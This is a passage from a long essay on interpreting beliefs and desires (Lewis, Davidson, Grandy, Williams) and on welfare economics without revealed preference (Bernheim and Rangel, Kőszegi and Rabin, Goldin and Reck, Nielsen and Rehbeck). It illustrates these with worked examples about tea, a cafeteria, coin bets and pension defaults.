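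Lewis then needed rules for deciding which belief or desire a given state is. He called the more important ones *principles of fit*. In a simplified version, we describe Karl by a set of probabilities P and a set of basic values U. P and U fit Karl if he would respond to any course of evidence e he might receive by doing whatever has the highest expected utility according to U and P(· | e), his probabilities after taking e into account. This includes evidence he never actually receives, so Karl may fear clowns without ever having met one, because he would run if he saw a red nose.

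Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter would have to know how a person understands her evidence before he could work out her beliefs. Elliott replies that in Lewis's theory the interpreter works out her experiences, beliefs and desires together. A state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because round things usually cause it, and partly because it leads to the beliefs and actions we expect of someone who has seen something round. Elliott adds that Lewis never expected preferences alone to settle a person's beliefs, so the failure of representation theorems to derive beliefs from preferences doesn't refute him.

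Solving for everything together removes the circularity but doesn't guarantee a single solution, and Lewis said that fit leaves far too many. He therefore added *principles of humanity*, which favour beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. They create a presumption against attributing to Karl a basic craving for a saucer of mud. They also count against attributing to him a malicious hope that his descendants will fare badly, when he behaves exactly as he would without it. Lewis gives priority to fit and uses the principles of humanity mainly to break ties. As Elliott points out, he never wrote out either set of principles in full.

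Elliott calls it a myth that Lewis's interpreter should make Karl as rational as possible, though many philosophers read Lewis this way. Lewis used idealised decision theory to sketch how beliefs and desires work, but he said repeatedly that real people fall short of it and that everyone knows they do. Folk psychology predicts only that people will be *near enough* to rational. Lewis's interpreter can therefore call the gambler's fallacy a common mistake about coins. An interpreter who wanted to maximise rationality would have to explain it as a special taste for certain bets.

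### Four constraints and a cup of tea

"Charity" covers several constraints that can conflict. Suppose Karl's flatmate has finished the milk and refilled the carton with oat drink. Karl pours some into his tea. He wants milk and thinks he is getting it. The table gives four other interpretations of what he does, each ruled out by a different constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires | An interpretation it excludes |
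|---|---|---|
| Formal rationality | Beliefs, desires and actions that hang together | He wants milky tea, thinks the carton holds ink, thinks ink would ruin the tea, and pours |
| Agreement with the interpreter | Beliefs and values like her own | He thinks the carton holds ink, and wants inky tea |
| Humanity | Beliefs and values that someone in his position would have | He knows that the carton holds oat drink, and wants oat drink |
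| Naturalness | Beliefs and desires with reasonably unified contents | He wants milk in his tea until the end of next year, and ink after that |

The lover of inky tea is perfectly coherent, so requiring formal rationality doesn't rule out that interpretation, but requiring agreement with the interpreter does. If the flatmate cares only about agreement, though, she should prefer the third interpretation to the truth, because it gives Karl a correct belief about the carton and a taste like hers. Under the principle of humanity, she would instead attribute to Karl the beliefs a person in his position would have. Nobody told him about the oat drink and the carton is labelled "milk", so that person would be wrong about what was in it.

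Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). It favours interpretations on which the links between a person's beliefs, her desires and the world resemble the interpreter's own, though the beliefs themselves may differ a great deal. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man who has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter takes him to be talking about the man in front of him, and to be wrong, because anyone might mistake the water for a martini.

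The interpretation of Karl as a future ink drinker poses a different kind of problem, because it fits everything he has done so far. Lewis had in mind the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour *grue*, which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects the next one to be blue. Lewis held that some contents are less natural than others, and that we shouldn't ascribe the unnatural ones without a special reason. He listed naturalness among the principles of humanity, but it is worth treating separately because it concerns what a person thinks about rather than the life she has led. The presumption against unnatural contents can be overridden, as when someone has vowed to give up milk on New Year's Day and so really does have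 a desire whose content includes a date.

Robert Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2019), treats rationality as more than coherence. It also includes *substantive rationality*, which means believing what one's evidence supports and wanting what one has reason to want. A person could coherently be certain that nothing exists outside a bubble around the places she visits, with desires adjusted so that she behaves like everyone else. But her evidence doesn't support this belief, so an interpretation that makes her substantively rational won't attribute it to her.

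Another of Williams's characters, the *option-fatalist*, is always certain that what she does is the only thing she could have done. With only one option, whatever she does is the best available, so her behaviour fits any desires. Elliott replies that reasonable beliefs, updated on ordinary experience, would not lead anyone to this view. He doubts that Williams can give the same reply, because Williams's interpreter settles what a person's options are before working out what she believes. Elliott would settle her options and beliefs together.

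### When people reason badly

A charity principle that required full rationality would misinterpret almost everybody, and none of these philosophers wanted one. But if the principle requires less, the interpreter has to decide how much less. Folk psychology has no exact standard for this, and Lewis accepted that it gives no definite answer in many unusual cases. It doesn't always give one in ordinary cases either. Joe could be a customer who likes to take what is nearest or one who gets distracted from what he came for, since both kinds of customer are familiar and both are close enough to rational.

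Davidson thought that much of what we call irrational needs no special explanation. A climber's ambitions and beliefs can explain why he climbs Everest without oxygen, even if doing so looks foolish. The difficult case for Davidson is someone who acts against her own best judgement, such as a smoker who concludes that, all things considered, she shouldn't have another cigarette, and then lights one. To explain this, he borrowed from Freud the idea that a mind contains several partly separate structures, each fairly coherent. On this account, the smoker's wish for a cigarette causes her to smoke, while her judgement that other things matter more is cut off from that process and has no effect.

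Dividing the mind allows the interpreter to find irrational behaviour in a creature that is rational on the whole. It also gives him a lot of freedom, since he can remove almost any incoherence by dividing the mind again. Davidson acknowledged that the less rational a person is, the less precisely anyone can say what she believes and wants.

Lewis's appeal to what is normal for human beings is another way to handle error. If Karl is in the state that works as a desire for fruit in most people, then he desires fruit, however badly he goes about getting it. Being in that state would make the interpretation correct, but we can't currently check for it, because neuroscientists can't pick out the desire for fruit in one brain and look for the same state in another.

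### Whose idea of reasonable?

Charity, humanity and substantive rationality all require someone to judge what is reasonable. Lewis anticipated the objection that we would only be consulting our own opinion, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair reply, but an interpreter's outlook can still be narrow. Davidson conceded that people have not agreed on standards of rationality outside logic and decision theory, and that we can't compare our standards with other people's without using our own. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently suggests there may be more than one folk psychology to consult.

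Suppose a doctor offers a painkiller to a monk with a broken leg. They share no language, and he pushes the pill away. He may want relief and think that the pill is useless, or he may know that it works and want to bear the pain with a clear head. The doctor thinks the pill works and values comfort, so on either interpretation he disagrees with her about one thing. She can't use the principle of agreement to work out which disagreement is likelier. If she finds it hard to imagine wanting to be in pain, she will probably decide that he is misinformed.

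The principle of humanity works better here because it requires the interpreter to consider the monk's history. If she learns that his order trains its members to endure discomfort, she has a reason to think that he means to refuse. But she still has to imagine what such training would do to her, and she may imagine it badly. Substantive rationality is less parochial in theory, because it is supposed to depend on what the monk really has reason to want, whatever she thinks. She can still apply it only through her own judgement of what those reasons are.

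### Celsius, Fahrenheit and the thief

Even an interpreter with excellent judgement may find that several interpretations pass every test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that no single way of determining what people mean and believe can ever be uniquely correct. Lewis was more hopeful. He granted that there may be several equally good ways to divide the sentences of Karl, the person being interpreted, into meaningful parts. He also granted that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he didn't accept that two *perfect* interpretations could disagree about what Karl believes or wants. Anyone who proved that his constraints allowed this, he wrote, "will have proved that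 we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and offered no proof.

Davidson treats the remaining indeterminacy as harmless, comparing it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit or, in one essay, between grams and ounces. An interpreter can assign different meanings to a speaker's words if he also assigns her different beliefs, just as someone can switch temperature scales if he also changes the numbers. The comparison suits Quine's rabbit example quite well, because a host who isn't sure whether his guest is asking for rabbit or for attached rabbit parts can serve the same dish either way.

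A thief steals things he has no use for, regrets it, promises to stop and steals again. One interpretation is that he wants to steal and makes the promises out of shame. Another is that he wants to stop and the thefts are lapses. Each treats part of his behaviour as a failure, so neither fits perfectly, but they may fit equally well. Having his sister do all his shopping, so that he never has to enter a shop, would help him if he wants to stop but frustrate him if he doesn't. Because the two interpretations disagree about whether her help would make him better off, they can't be converted into each other the way 38 °C can be converted into 100.4 °F, which is the same fever and gets the same treatment from a doctor.

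Davidson's defenders could reply that further evidence would usually decide such a case. The thief might ask his sister to take his wallet, or resent her when she offers. Often that would be enough, but if his desires really are confused, he may do both, and more evidence of the same kind would only confirm his confusion. The defenders might then say that there is no fact about which account is right, so his sister can't get it wrong. Even if they are correct, her choice will affect her brother's life, unlike a choice between units of measurement, so she still needs a reason for it.

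The comparison with temperature does suggest that the thief's sister could sensibly rely only on what holds under every surviving interpretation. It makes no sense to say that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, but 20 °C is hotter on both scales. Both accounts of the thief probably imply that he doesn't want to go to prison, so she can find him a lawyer, but they don't imply the same thing about the shopping.

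## Can welfare be judged without deciding which choices are mistakes?

The thief's sister can safely act on whatever both accounts of her brother agree about. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict. An economist can apply this rule without knowing what the person was trying to achieve or which choices were mistakes. The rule works well for people whose choices conflict only occasionally. But it depends on assumptions about which features of a choice count as framing, and it treats any choice that never varies as a guide to the person's welfare.

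### The unambiguous choice relation

Traditional theory describes a choice by its menu, the set of available options. Bernheim and Rangel add a frame, and call the menu and frame together a *generalised choice situation*. The frame might be the order in which the options are listed, when the person has to decide, the option she gets if she does nothing, or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. The economist needs to know what she would choose in each situation, but not why.

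Bernheim and Rangel count x as better for a person than y if she *unambiguously chooses* x over y, meaning that she never takes y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the choice is framed. If she sometimes takes x when y is available and sometimes takes y when x is available, they don't rank the two. For someone who satisfies the standard axioms and whose choices don't depend on framing, this ranking is her ordinary revealed preference.

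Joe never takes the stale sandwich when he could have cake or fruit, so cake and fruit both rank above it. Between cake and fruit, he takes whichever comes first, so neither ranks above the other. The cafeteria director can therefore replace his sandwich with either, without deciding whether he is a fruit lover or a cake lover.

Leaving cake and fruit unranked is different from calling them equally good. If they were equally good, cake with a small discount would be better than fruit. But Joe would pay a little extra for whatever is at the front, so he turns down the discounted cake when the fruit is in front, and the criterion still doesn't rank the discounted cake above the fruit.

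### Why the ranking never goes in a circle

Suppose a customer chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. When all three are available, she chooses tea. The criterion's ranking has no cycle, even though her choices between pairs form one. She never chooses coffee when she could have tea, or juice when she could have coffee, so the criterion ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. It doesn't rank tea against juice, because she chooses juice when the only alternative is tea, but tea when all three are available.

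If the ranking put tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea, she could never take anything from a menu of all three. Tea would rule out coffee, coffee would rule out juice, and juice would rule out tea. But she has to take something, so the ranking can't contain this circle. The same argument rules out longer ones.

Bernheim and Rangel rule out circles by assuming only that the person chooses something in every situation and that the economist considers every finite set of options as a menu. If the economist considers only pairs, the customer's circle comes back. Wang and colleagues offered language models only pairs, so a ranking built from those choices alone could contain circles.

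The ranking can still have gaps. For example, tea can rank above coffee, and coffee above juice, without tea ranking above juice. This is good enough for most purposes, because every finite menu still contains at least one option that no other option ranks above. Nobody could charge a helper who follows the ranking a fee for each step in a series of supposed improvements that ends at the option it started from.

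### Never overruling a choice

A welfare criterion *overrules* a choice if it ranks something else on the menu above what the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never overrules a choice, and that it ranks more pairs of options than any other criterion with this property.

To see why, suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y and theirs doesn't. Then there must be some situation in which the person chooses y although x is available, because otherwise both criteria would rank x above y. The rival criterion overrules her choice in that situation. For example, anyone who says fruit is better for Joe than cake overrules his choice on every day when the cake comes first. A criterion that ranked nothing would never overrule anyone either, but it would be useless.

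An option can also pass the criterion even if a person never chooses it from a particular menu. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best for her when there are thirty jams, since that is what she chooses, or strawberry may be best and she may be overwhelmed by the number of jams. Her choices support both views, and the criterion allows both.

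### Saving with a present bias

Many people plan to save and then spend the money when it arrives. The usual model of this has two numbers. The first, δ, represents ordinary impatience and reduces the value of an enjoyment a little for each period of delay. The second, β, represents *present bias* and reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate.

Suppose δ is 0.8 per month, β is 0.5, and a worker will get a bonus in February. Spending it then would give her 10 units of enjoyment, and spending it in March would give her more. In January both options are in the future, so she compares 4 (0.5 × 0.8 × 10) with 0.32 (0.5 × 0.8²) times the March enjoyment. In February she compares 10 with 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) times the March enjoyment.

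| Enjoyment in March | Her choice in January | Her choice in February | Bernheim and Rangel's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | spend (4 against 3.84) | spend (10 against 4.8) | spending above saving |
| 20 | save (6.4 against 4) | spend (10 against 8) | none |
| 30 | save (9.6 against 4) | save (12 against 10) | saving above spending |

Economists often settle the middle case by treating β as a mistake and leaving it out, so that saving counts as the better choice. But one could hold instead that people appreciate rewards properly only in the moment and think about them too abstractly from a distance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) wonders whether economists who always favour the long view are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them.

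For longer plans, Bernheim and Rangel consider every way of spreading the decision over time, and assume that the person foresees her own later choices. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the enjoyments from plan A, and b₁, b₂, b₃ those from plan B, then A ranks above B exactly when

a₁ + βδa₂ + (βδ)²a₃ + … > b₁ + βδb₂ + βδ²b₃ + …

Present bias reduces the later enjoyments in B once, but it reduces those in A again for every further period, so A has to be much better to rank above B. Bernheim and Rangel warn that when periods are short, the criterion may be useful only for short-term problems, such as putting off a chore, and not for retirement. By their formula, with a β of 0.95 and periods of a day, a treat a year from now ranks above another on the same date only if it is over a hundred million times as enjoyable.

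Bernheim describes how someone could choose a smaller treat over a larger one. Suppose she must choose today, but if she takes the larger treat, she may swap it tomorrow for something else. She knows that she will find the swap irresistible tomorrow, and today she thinks it a terrible idea, so she takes the smaller treat to be safe. Bernheim argues that anyone who finds this result absurd has in effect decided that a choice made in stages like this shouldn't count. If the economist counts only choices that settle everything at once, the best plan within an ordinary budget is the one the person would commit to at the start. When the first period is short, this standard nearly agrees with the criterion that leaves out β.

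### A gain becomes a range

Economists often measure a change by the payment that would make up for it. Suppose coffee goes up from $2 to $3 a cup, and a customer cuts down from five cups a week to four. She needs $4 a week for the cups she still buys, plus v − 2 dollars for the fifth cup she gives up, where v is what that cup is worth to her in dollars.

Now suppose v varies between $1.50 and $3.50 depending on the frame, perhaps because a number on a poster influences what she will pay. The payment she needs then varies between $3.50 and $5.50. In every frame, she would choose the new situation if paid more than $5.50 a week and the old one if paid less than $3.50. For payments in between, the criterion doesn't rank the two situations. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as the influence of frames shrinks, such a range narrows to the single figure that standard economics would give.

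If only the frame changes, the range always includes zero. Moving the fruit to the front of the counter therefore has no clear effect on Joe's welfare, even though it changes what he eats. This is a serious limitation, because the cafeteria director wanted to know how to arrange the food.

### When almost nothing ranks

An easily influenced shopper's choices may give the economist no ranking at all. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar account of menus and frames. In one of their examples, a buyer multiplies the weight she gives each product by the number of advertisements for it, and buys the product with the highest result. With enough advertising she will buy anything, so she doesn't unambiguously choose any product over any other. Yet someone who knew her procedure could work out the weights.

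Random slips cause the same trouble, because a Boltzmann-rational person chooses every option on the menu some of the time. The economist might ignore rare choices, but Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with that. He can invent any number of slightly different frames, so there is no obvious way to count how often she makes each choice. And she may think most clearly in a rare frame, for example because someone has explained the options in a way she understands.

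The coarseness also makes one of their more striking results less impressive. They prove that competitive markets are efficient however strangely consumers behave, as long as firms maximise profits and the economist counts every choice. "Efficient" here means that no other feasible allocation is unambiguously better for everybody, which is a low bar when most consumers are easily swayed by advertising.

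### Suspect situations

To get a finer ranking, Bernheim and Rangel let the economist leave out *suspect* situations, in which a person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked something, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what would follow from her choice. Leaving out a situation can remove conflicts between choices but can't create them, so the ranking either stays the same or becomes finer.

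Evidence that a choice is a mistake has to come from something other than its conflict with another choice. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows that he can't process what he sees, the economist has good reason to trust the choice of x. A simple test of what he knew about the options may also be enough.

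Impaired self-control is harder to establish, because taking a reward early may only show that someone wants it early. Bernheim and Rangel do accept the case of addiction, citing evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. When an addict meets those cues, the system exaggerates the coming reward, so Bernheim and Rangel treat his choice as based on bad information. They would rather rely on choices he makes when the cues are absent, such as a commitment made in advance. They add that evidence that an impairment stops people from carrying out their own decisions could also matter.

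Bernheim's later paper separates judgements about outcomes from judgements about how to get them. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Her choice of box is a mistake even though nothing is wrong with her taste in fruit. Bernheim calls a choice mistaken if the person misunderstood her options, given the information she had, and would choose something else from the same menu if she understood them. The economist can leave out Norma's choice when judging her welfare once he knows that she forgot about the pears, even if he never learns what she expected to find.

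Her own remarks can help, but he has to interpret them carefully. If she opens the box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she forgot there were pears inside, she has identified a gap in her memory.

Suppose the director finds that Joe never looks past the first dish. His choice of fruit when fruit comes first is then as suspect as his choice of cake when cake does, so she can't keep only the choices she approves of. She would have to find out what he takes after looking at everything, perhaps by asking him to name every dish aloud before he chooses. He may then take fruit every time, or he may still take whatever is in front.

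The director might also let Joe decide which counter he would rather choose from. Bernheim and Rangel think this settles little, because it is just another choice made in another frame. If it conflicts with his other choices, she still needs a reason to give it more weight than the others. She also can't rely only on choices between two dishes, where people are perhaps least confused, because the proof that the ranking contains no circles requires choices from larger menus.

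### Would a model of the chooser do better?

Salant and Rubinstein show that an economist who ignores how people choose can miss some of their preferences. Suppose a diner likes salad best, then soup, then pie, but always reads the menu in the order soup, pie, salad. When she is in a hurry, she reads only the first dish or two and takes the best of those. She never takes pie when there is soup, so an economist looking only at her choices can rank soup above pie. But she takes salad only when she reads far enough, so the economist can't rank salad above either of the others, even though the diner likes it best.

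One dish ranks above another here only if she both notices it sooner and likes it better. The ranking treats her reading order and her taste alike, so swapping them would not change it. An economist who knew which one was her taste could recommend the salad.

Salant and Rubinstein's examples often assume an underlying preference like the diner's, but their general framework doesn't require one. Their ranking puts x above y when the person chooses x in every frame where only x and y are offered. Because it uses only pairs, it can rank more options than Bernheim and Rangel's, but it can put x above y, y above z and z above x unless the person's choices meet further conditions. Salant and Rubinstein also have reservations about treating what people choose as a measure of their well-being.

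In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) contrast "model-less" welfare economics with a "model-based" approach. They argue for the model-based approach but acknowledge that it has problems too. The diner example shows why a policymaker who sees inconsistent choices might want a model of the process behind them. With a model, the policymaker can often rank options that Bernheim and Rangel would have to leave unranked.

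Bernheim objects that a model can predict every choice correctly and still not determine what is good for people. Suppose people give each option two scores, s and u, reject every option whose u is too low, and choose the remaining option with the highest s. One economist could say that u measures how good an option is for them and s measures how noticeable it is. Another could say the reverse. A third could say that both scores measure things people want and struggle to reconcile. All three predict the same choices, so no experiment on choices can show who is right. Bernheim made the same objection to an earlier model by Manzini and Mariotti, in which a person first rules out whole categories of options and then takes the one she prefers from the rest. An economist could just as well treat the first step as her preference, which is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

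In his later paper Bernheim tries to accommodate both approaches with a two-step method. The economist first decides which choices deserve deference, then applies the unambiguous choice relation to those. He can use a model in the first step if he has good evidence for it. For example, if eye-tracking showed that the diner often stops reading early, the economist would count only the occasions when she read everything, and would rank salad first. Rubinstein and Salant had raised an objection based on a model of choosing from lists, and Bernheim similarly replies that they skipped the first step. If the economist has no such evidence, he can leave some options unranked, or report how the ranking changes under different views about which choices count.

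This is a good answer, but it gives up some of the original independence from psychology. The economist needs much of the evidence that a modeller would need, though often less, because he only has to know that the diner stopped reading, not how her attention works in general. Many researchers have gone further, increasingly modelling both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions, as Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*.

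### What makes something a frame?

Before applying any of this, the economist has to decide what belongs to an option and what belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which Joe chooses his lunch would no longer apply if the director chose for him, so it is part of the frame. Hunger while choosing is also part of the frame, but hunger while eating is part of the option.

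The test is practical, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to frames. In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal (2010) argue, against Bernheim and Rangel and against Salant and Rubinstein, that frames matter for welfare even if the person can't alter them when she chooses. Bernheim defends the usual assumption of indifference partly on the grounds that welfare analysis needs it. For example, if a man cares about ordering his own lunch as well as about what he eats, his orders don't show what to serve him when someone else orders. But this difficulty isn't evidence that he doesn't care who orders.

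The answer matters for Joe, whose choices don't conflict if he simply likes having what is at the front. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method works wherever the economist draws the line, and that it helps people who disagree see that they disagree about where to draw it. They are right, but drawing the line is then a normative assumption. Bernheim suggests asking people what they care about, which again relies on what Joe says about himself.

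### The same mistake in every frame

If someone makes the same mistake in every frame, her choices never conflict, and the mistaken choice counts as better for her under the criterion. Bernheim responds with the example of Norman, who never orders salad. An economist claims that Norman really prefers salad but that habit always stops him from ordering it. If Norman would not order a salad in any situation, Bernheim is unwilling to accept that Norman would be better off with one by his own judgement. Bernheim thinks that anyone who allows such claims could justify almost anything.

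Some constant mistakes are easier to find than this suggests. A patient may refuse a medicine in every situation because she believes it is poison. A doctor who knows it isn't has reason to doubt that her refusals are a good guide to her welfare. The choice that counts is the one she would make if she knew it wasn't poison. She hasn't made that choice yet, so the doctor has to predict it, or convince her and see what she chooses.

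This method can't handle the Joe who loves stale sandwiches and always takes what he likes least, because he could be correctly informed about everything on the counter. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks the stale sandwich last for him too. Bernheim acknowledges that economists can't tell good from bad at all unless they rule out people who systematically choose the worst option. His later paper does this by assuming that people choose what they judge to be best for themselves. Almost everyone would accept that assumption about Joe, but it is normative.

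## How can a choice be shown to be a mistake?

Bernheim and Rangel let an economist set aside choices that a person made because she misunderstood her options, but only if there is evidence of the misunderstanding. Economists have looked for such evidence in the person's other choices, in psychological models of error, in people whom framing doesn't affect, and in experiments where people reconsider what they chose. Some of this evidence is convincing, but each method also relies on a normative assumption because, as Kőszegi and Rabin showed, choices alone cannot reveal what is good for someone.

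### Betting on a coin

Kőszegi and Rabin consider a bettor who thinks tails is due after a run of heads. They first infer what she believes, then use that belief to infer what she prefers.

After three heads, she chose $85 on heads and $120 on tails over $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Suppose an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, and let p be the probability she gives to tails. Her choice implies that

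85(1 − p) + 120p > 120(1 − p) + 90p,

so p is more than 35/65, or about 0.54. After three tails, her mirror-image choice implies that she gives heads more than 0.54. Since the coin is fair, she is wrong both times.

Now she bets for fruit and, after three heads, prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she thought the coin was fair, she would be giving up a piece of fruit for nothing. But if she gives tails a probability of, for example, 0.7, and every piece of a given fruit is worth the same to her, the choice makes sense as long as an orange is worth more than about 1.8 apples. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she would pick oranges if someone simply offered her either fruit, although nobody has seen her do so. If she had given tails a probability of 0.3, the same bet would have shown that she preferred apples, so the economist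 has to know her belief before he can work out her taste.

The calculation with dollars assumes that she values money in proportion to the amount. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) avoid this assumption by varying the chance of winning instead of the prize. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45 per cent chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 55 per cent chance. Choosing tails shows that she gives tails a probability above 0.55, however much she values a dollar.

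The method still needs the normative assumption that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, and this can fail for events other than coin flips. Many small investors trade so often that fees take a large part of their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may overrate the shares they buy, and Kőszegi and Rabin suggest offering them bets on those shares to find out which. But an investor who already owns shares is poorer when the market falls, so she may bet on a fall because she would need the money then. Like the farmer's choice of contract, her bet depends on both her beliefs and her needs.

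People can also bet on their own behaviour. Suppose a woman can choose to be paid a small sum either for exercising this evening or for watching television. Every time she is offered this choice, she picks exercise and then watches television. If she wants the money, she has overestimated her self-control. The inference is weaker if she exercises one evening in four, because she may have picked exercise to encourage herself.

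Kőszegi and Rabin also cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts said what they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Addicts who weren't craving the drug at the time offered significantly less than those who were, even though both groups would receive the dose in the same future situation. Experienced addicts therefore seem to misjudge a craving when they aren't feeling it.

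Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may not be clear which of her choices to respect. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that in advance, but asks for anaesthetic during labour. If her prediction was wrong because she had failed to imagine the pain, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare, but if she wanted a natural birth and couldn't hold out, her earlier choice is. The failed prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations, though Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can look for other behaviour that would.

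### Subtracting a known bias

Another approach starts with a psychological theory of how people go wrong and removes the predicted errors from their choices. Prospect theory describes two common patterns in choices between gambles. In *probability weighting*, people act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. In *loss aversion*, they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker treated both patterns as irrational and showed how to remove them. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, describes the result as people's "true tastes", which are better suited to judging welfare.

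Suppose a patient has a bad knee. An operation would restore her to full health, which is worth 1 to her, or leave her in a wheelchair, which is worth 0. She says she would be indifferent about having the operation if it had a 90 per cent chance of success. If she maximises expected utility, living with the bad knee must be worth 0.9.

Now suppose instead that she compares both results with her present state, and has biases of the typical size that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. She then gives the 90 per cent chance of improvement a weight of 0.71 and the 10 per cent chance of the wheelchair a weight of 0.17, and counts losses 2.25 times. If u is the value of living with the knee, her indifference means that

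0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u,

so u is about 0.65. If the operation actually succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the uncorrected figure advises against it and the corrected one recommends it, even though the patient herself would refuse.

The normative assumption is that the patient ought to maximise expected utility, so any departure from it is an error. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky themselves expected the departures to have "normatively unacceptable consequences". But the patient may, on reflection, care about not ending up worse off than she is now, and then the correction removes something she really wants. The corrected value also depends on what she compares the results with. If she thinks of the wheelchair as her starting point, nothing counts as a loss and the corrected value is 0.71. Critics object, too, that the method assumes there is a rational agent inside her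 whose preferences the biases distort.

### People who ignore the frame

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck's "Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects" (2020) starts with people who choose the same option in every frame. In Thaler and Sunstein's pension example, 49 per cent of employees joined when they had to sign up and 86 per cent when they had to opt out. If the two groups were alike, and making an option the default never drove anyone away from it, then 49 per cent would join and 14 per cent would stay out under either rule, while the other 37 per cent would follow the default. Of the 63 per cent who choose consistently, 78 per cent would join.

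Goldin and Reck take these consistent choices to show what the employees prefer. This assumes that the default doesn't matter to them for its own sake, and that they aren't making the same mistake under both rules.

An employer who has to choose a default needs to know about the other 37 per cent, since they are the only people whose enrolment depends on it. To apply the figure of 78 per cent to them, an economist has to assume that following the default has nothing to do with wanting a pension. This could easily be false. For example, younger employees might follow the default more often and also have more urgent uses for their money. Goldin and Reck's framework allows the economist to make the comparison within groups of similar people. Here is an invented breakdown of 100 employees that fits the study's totals:

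| Employees | Always join | Never join | Follow the default | Share of consistent choosers who join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 older | 35 | 5 | 10 | 88% |
| 50 younger | 14 | 9 | 27 | 61% |

If the followers in each age group want the same as the consistent choosers of their age, about 25 of the 37 followers want to join, or 68 per cent. This estimate is lower because most of the followers are young. Enrolment decisions can't confirm that the two groups want the same at each age, but without some such assumption, the share of followers who want to join could be anything from none to all.

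### Letting people correct themselves

Another approach is to ask people whether they made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, at Ohio State University. They first presented six axioms of rational choice as rules, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made according to it or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations of the axioms. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions might determine their pay.

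For instance, a participant might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 when the alternatives are a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. Without the last option, she takes the 40 per cent chance of $6. This violates the rule that removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice.

To check that people weren't accepting rules just to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Participants accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent of the time. But accepting an axiom didn't help them follow it. Those who accepted an axiom violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

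The table shows what they did about the conflicts, leaving out a few mixed responses:

| Axiom they had accepted | Changed their choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an option you didn't choose | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
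| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, even if it changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Choose the same way after mixing both lotteries with a third | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Overall, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. For the opposite rules, they changed their choices in 20 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person revises it to fit an axiom she still accepts. They make the normative assumption that her revised choices reflect what she wants better than her original ones. The assumption is reasonable because she now knows more about what her choices imply, but she may also be tired, confused or keen to look consistent when she revises them.

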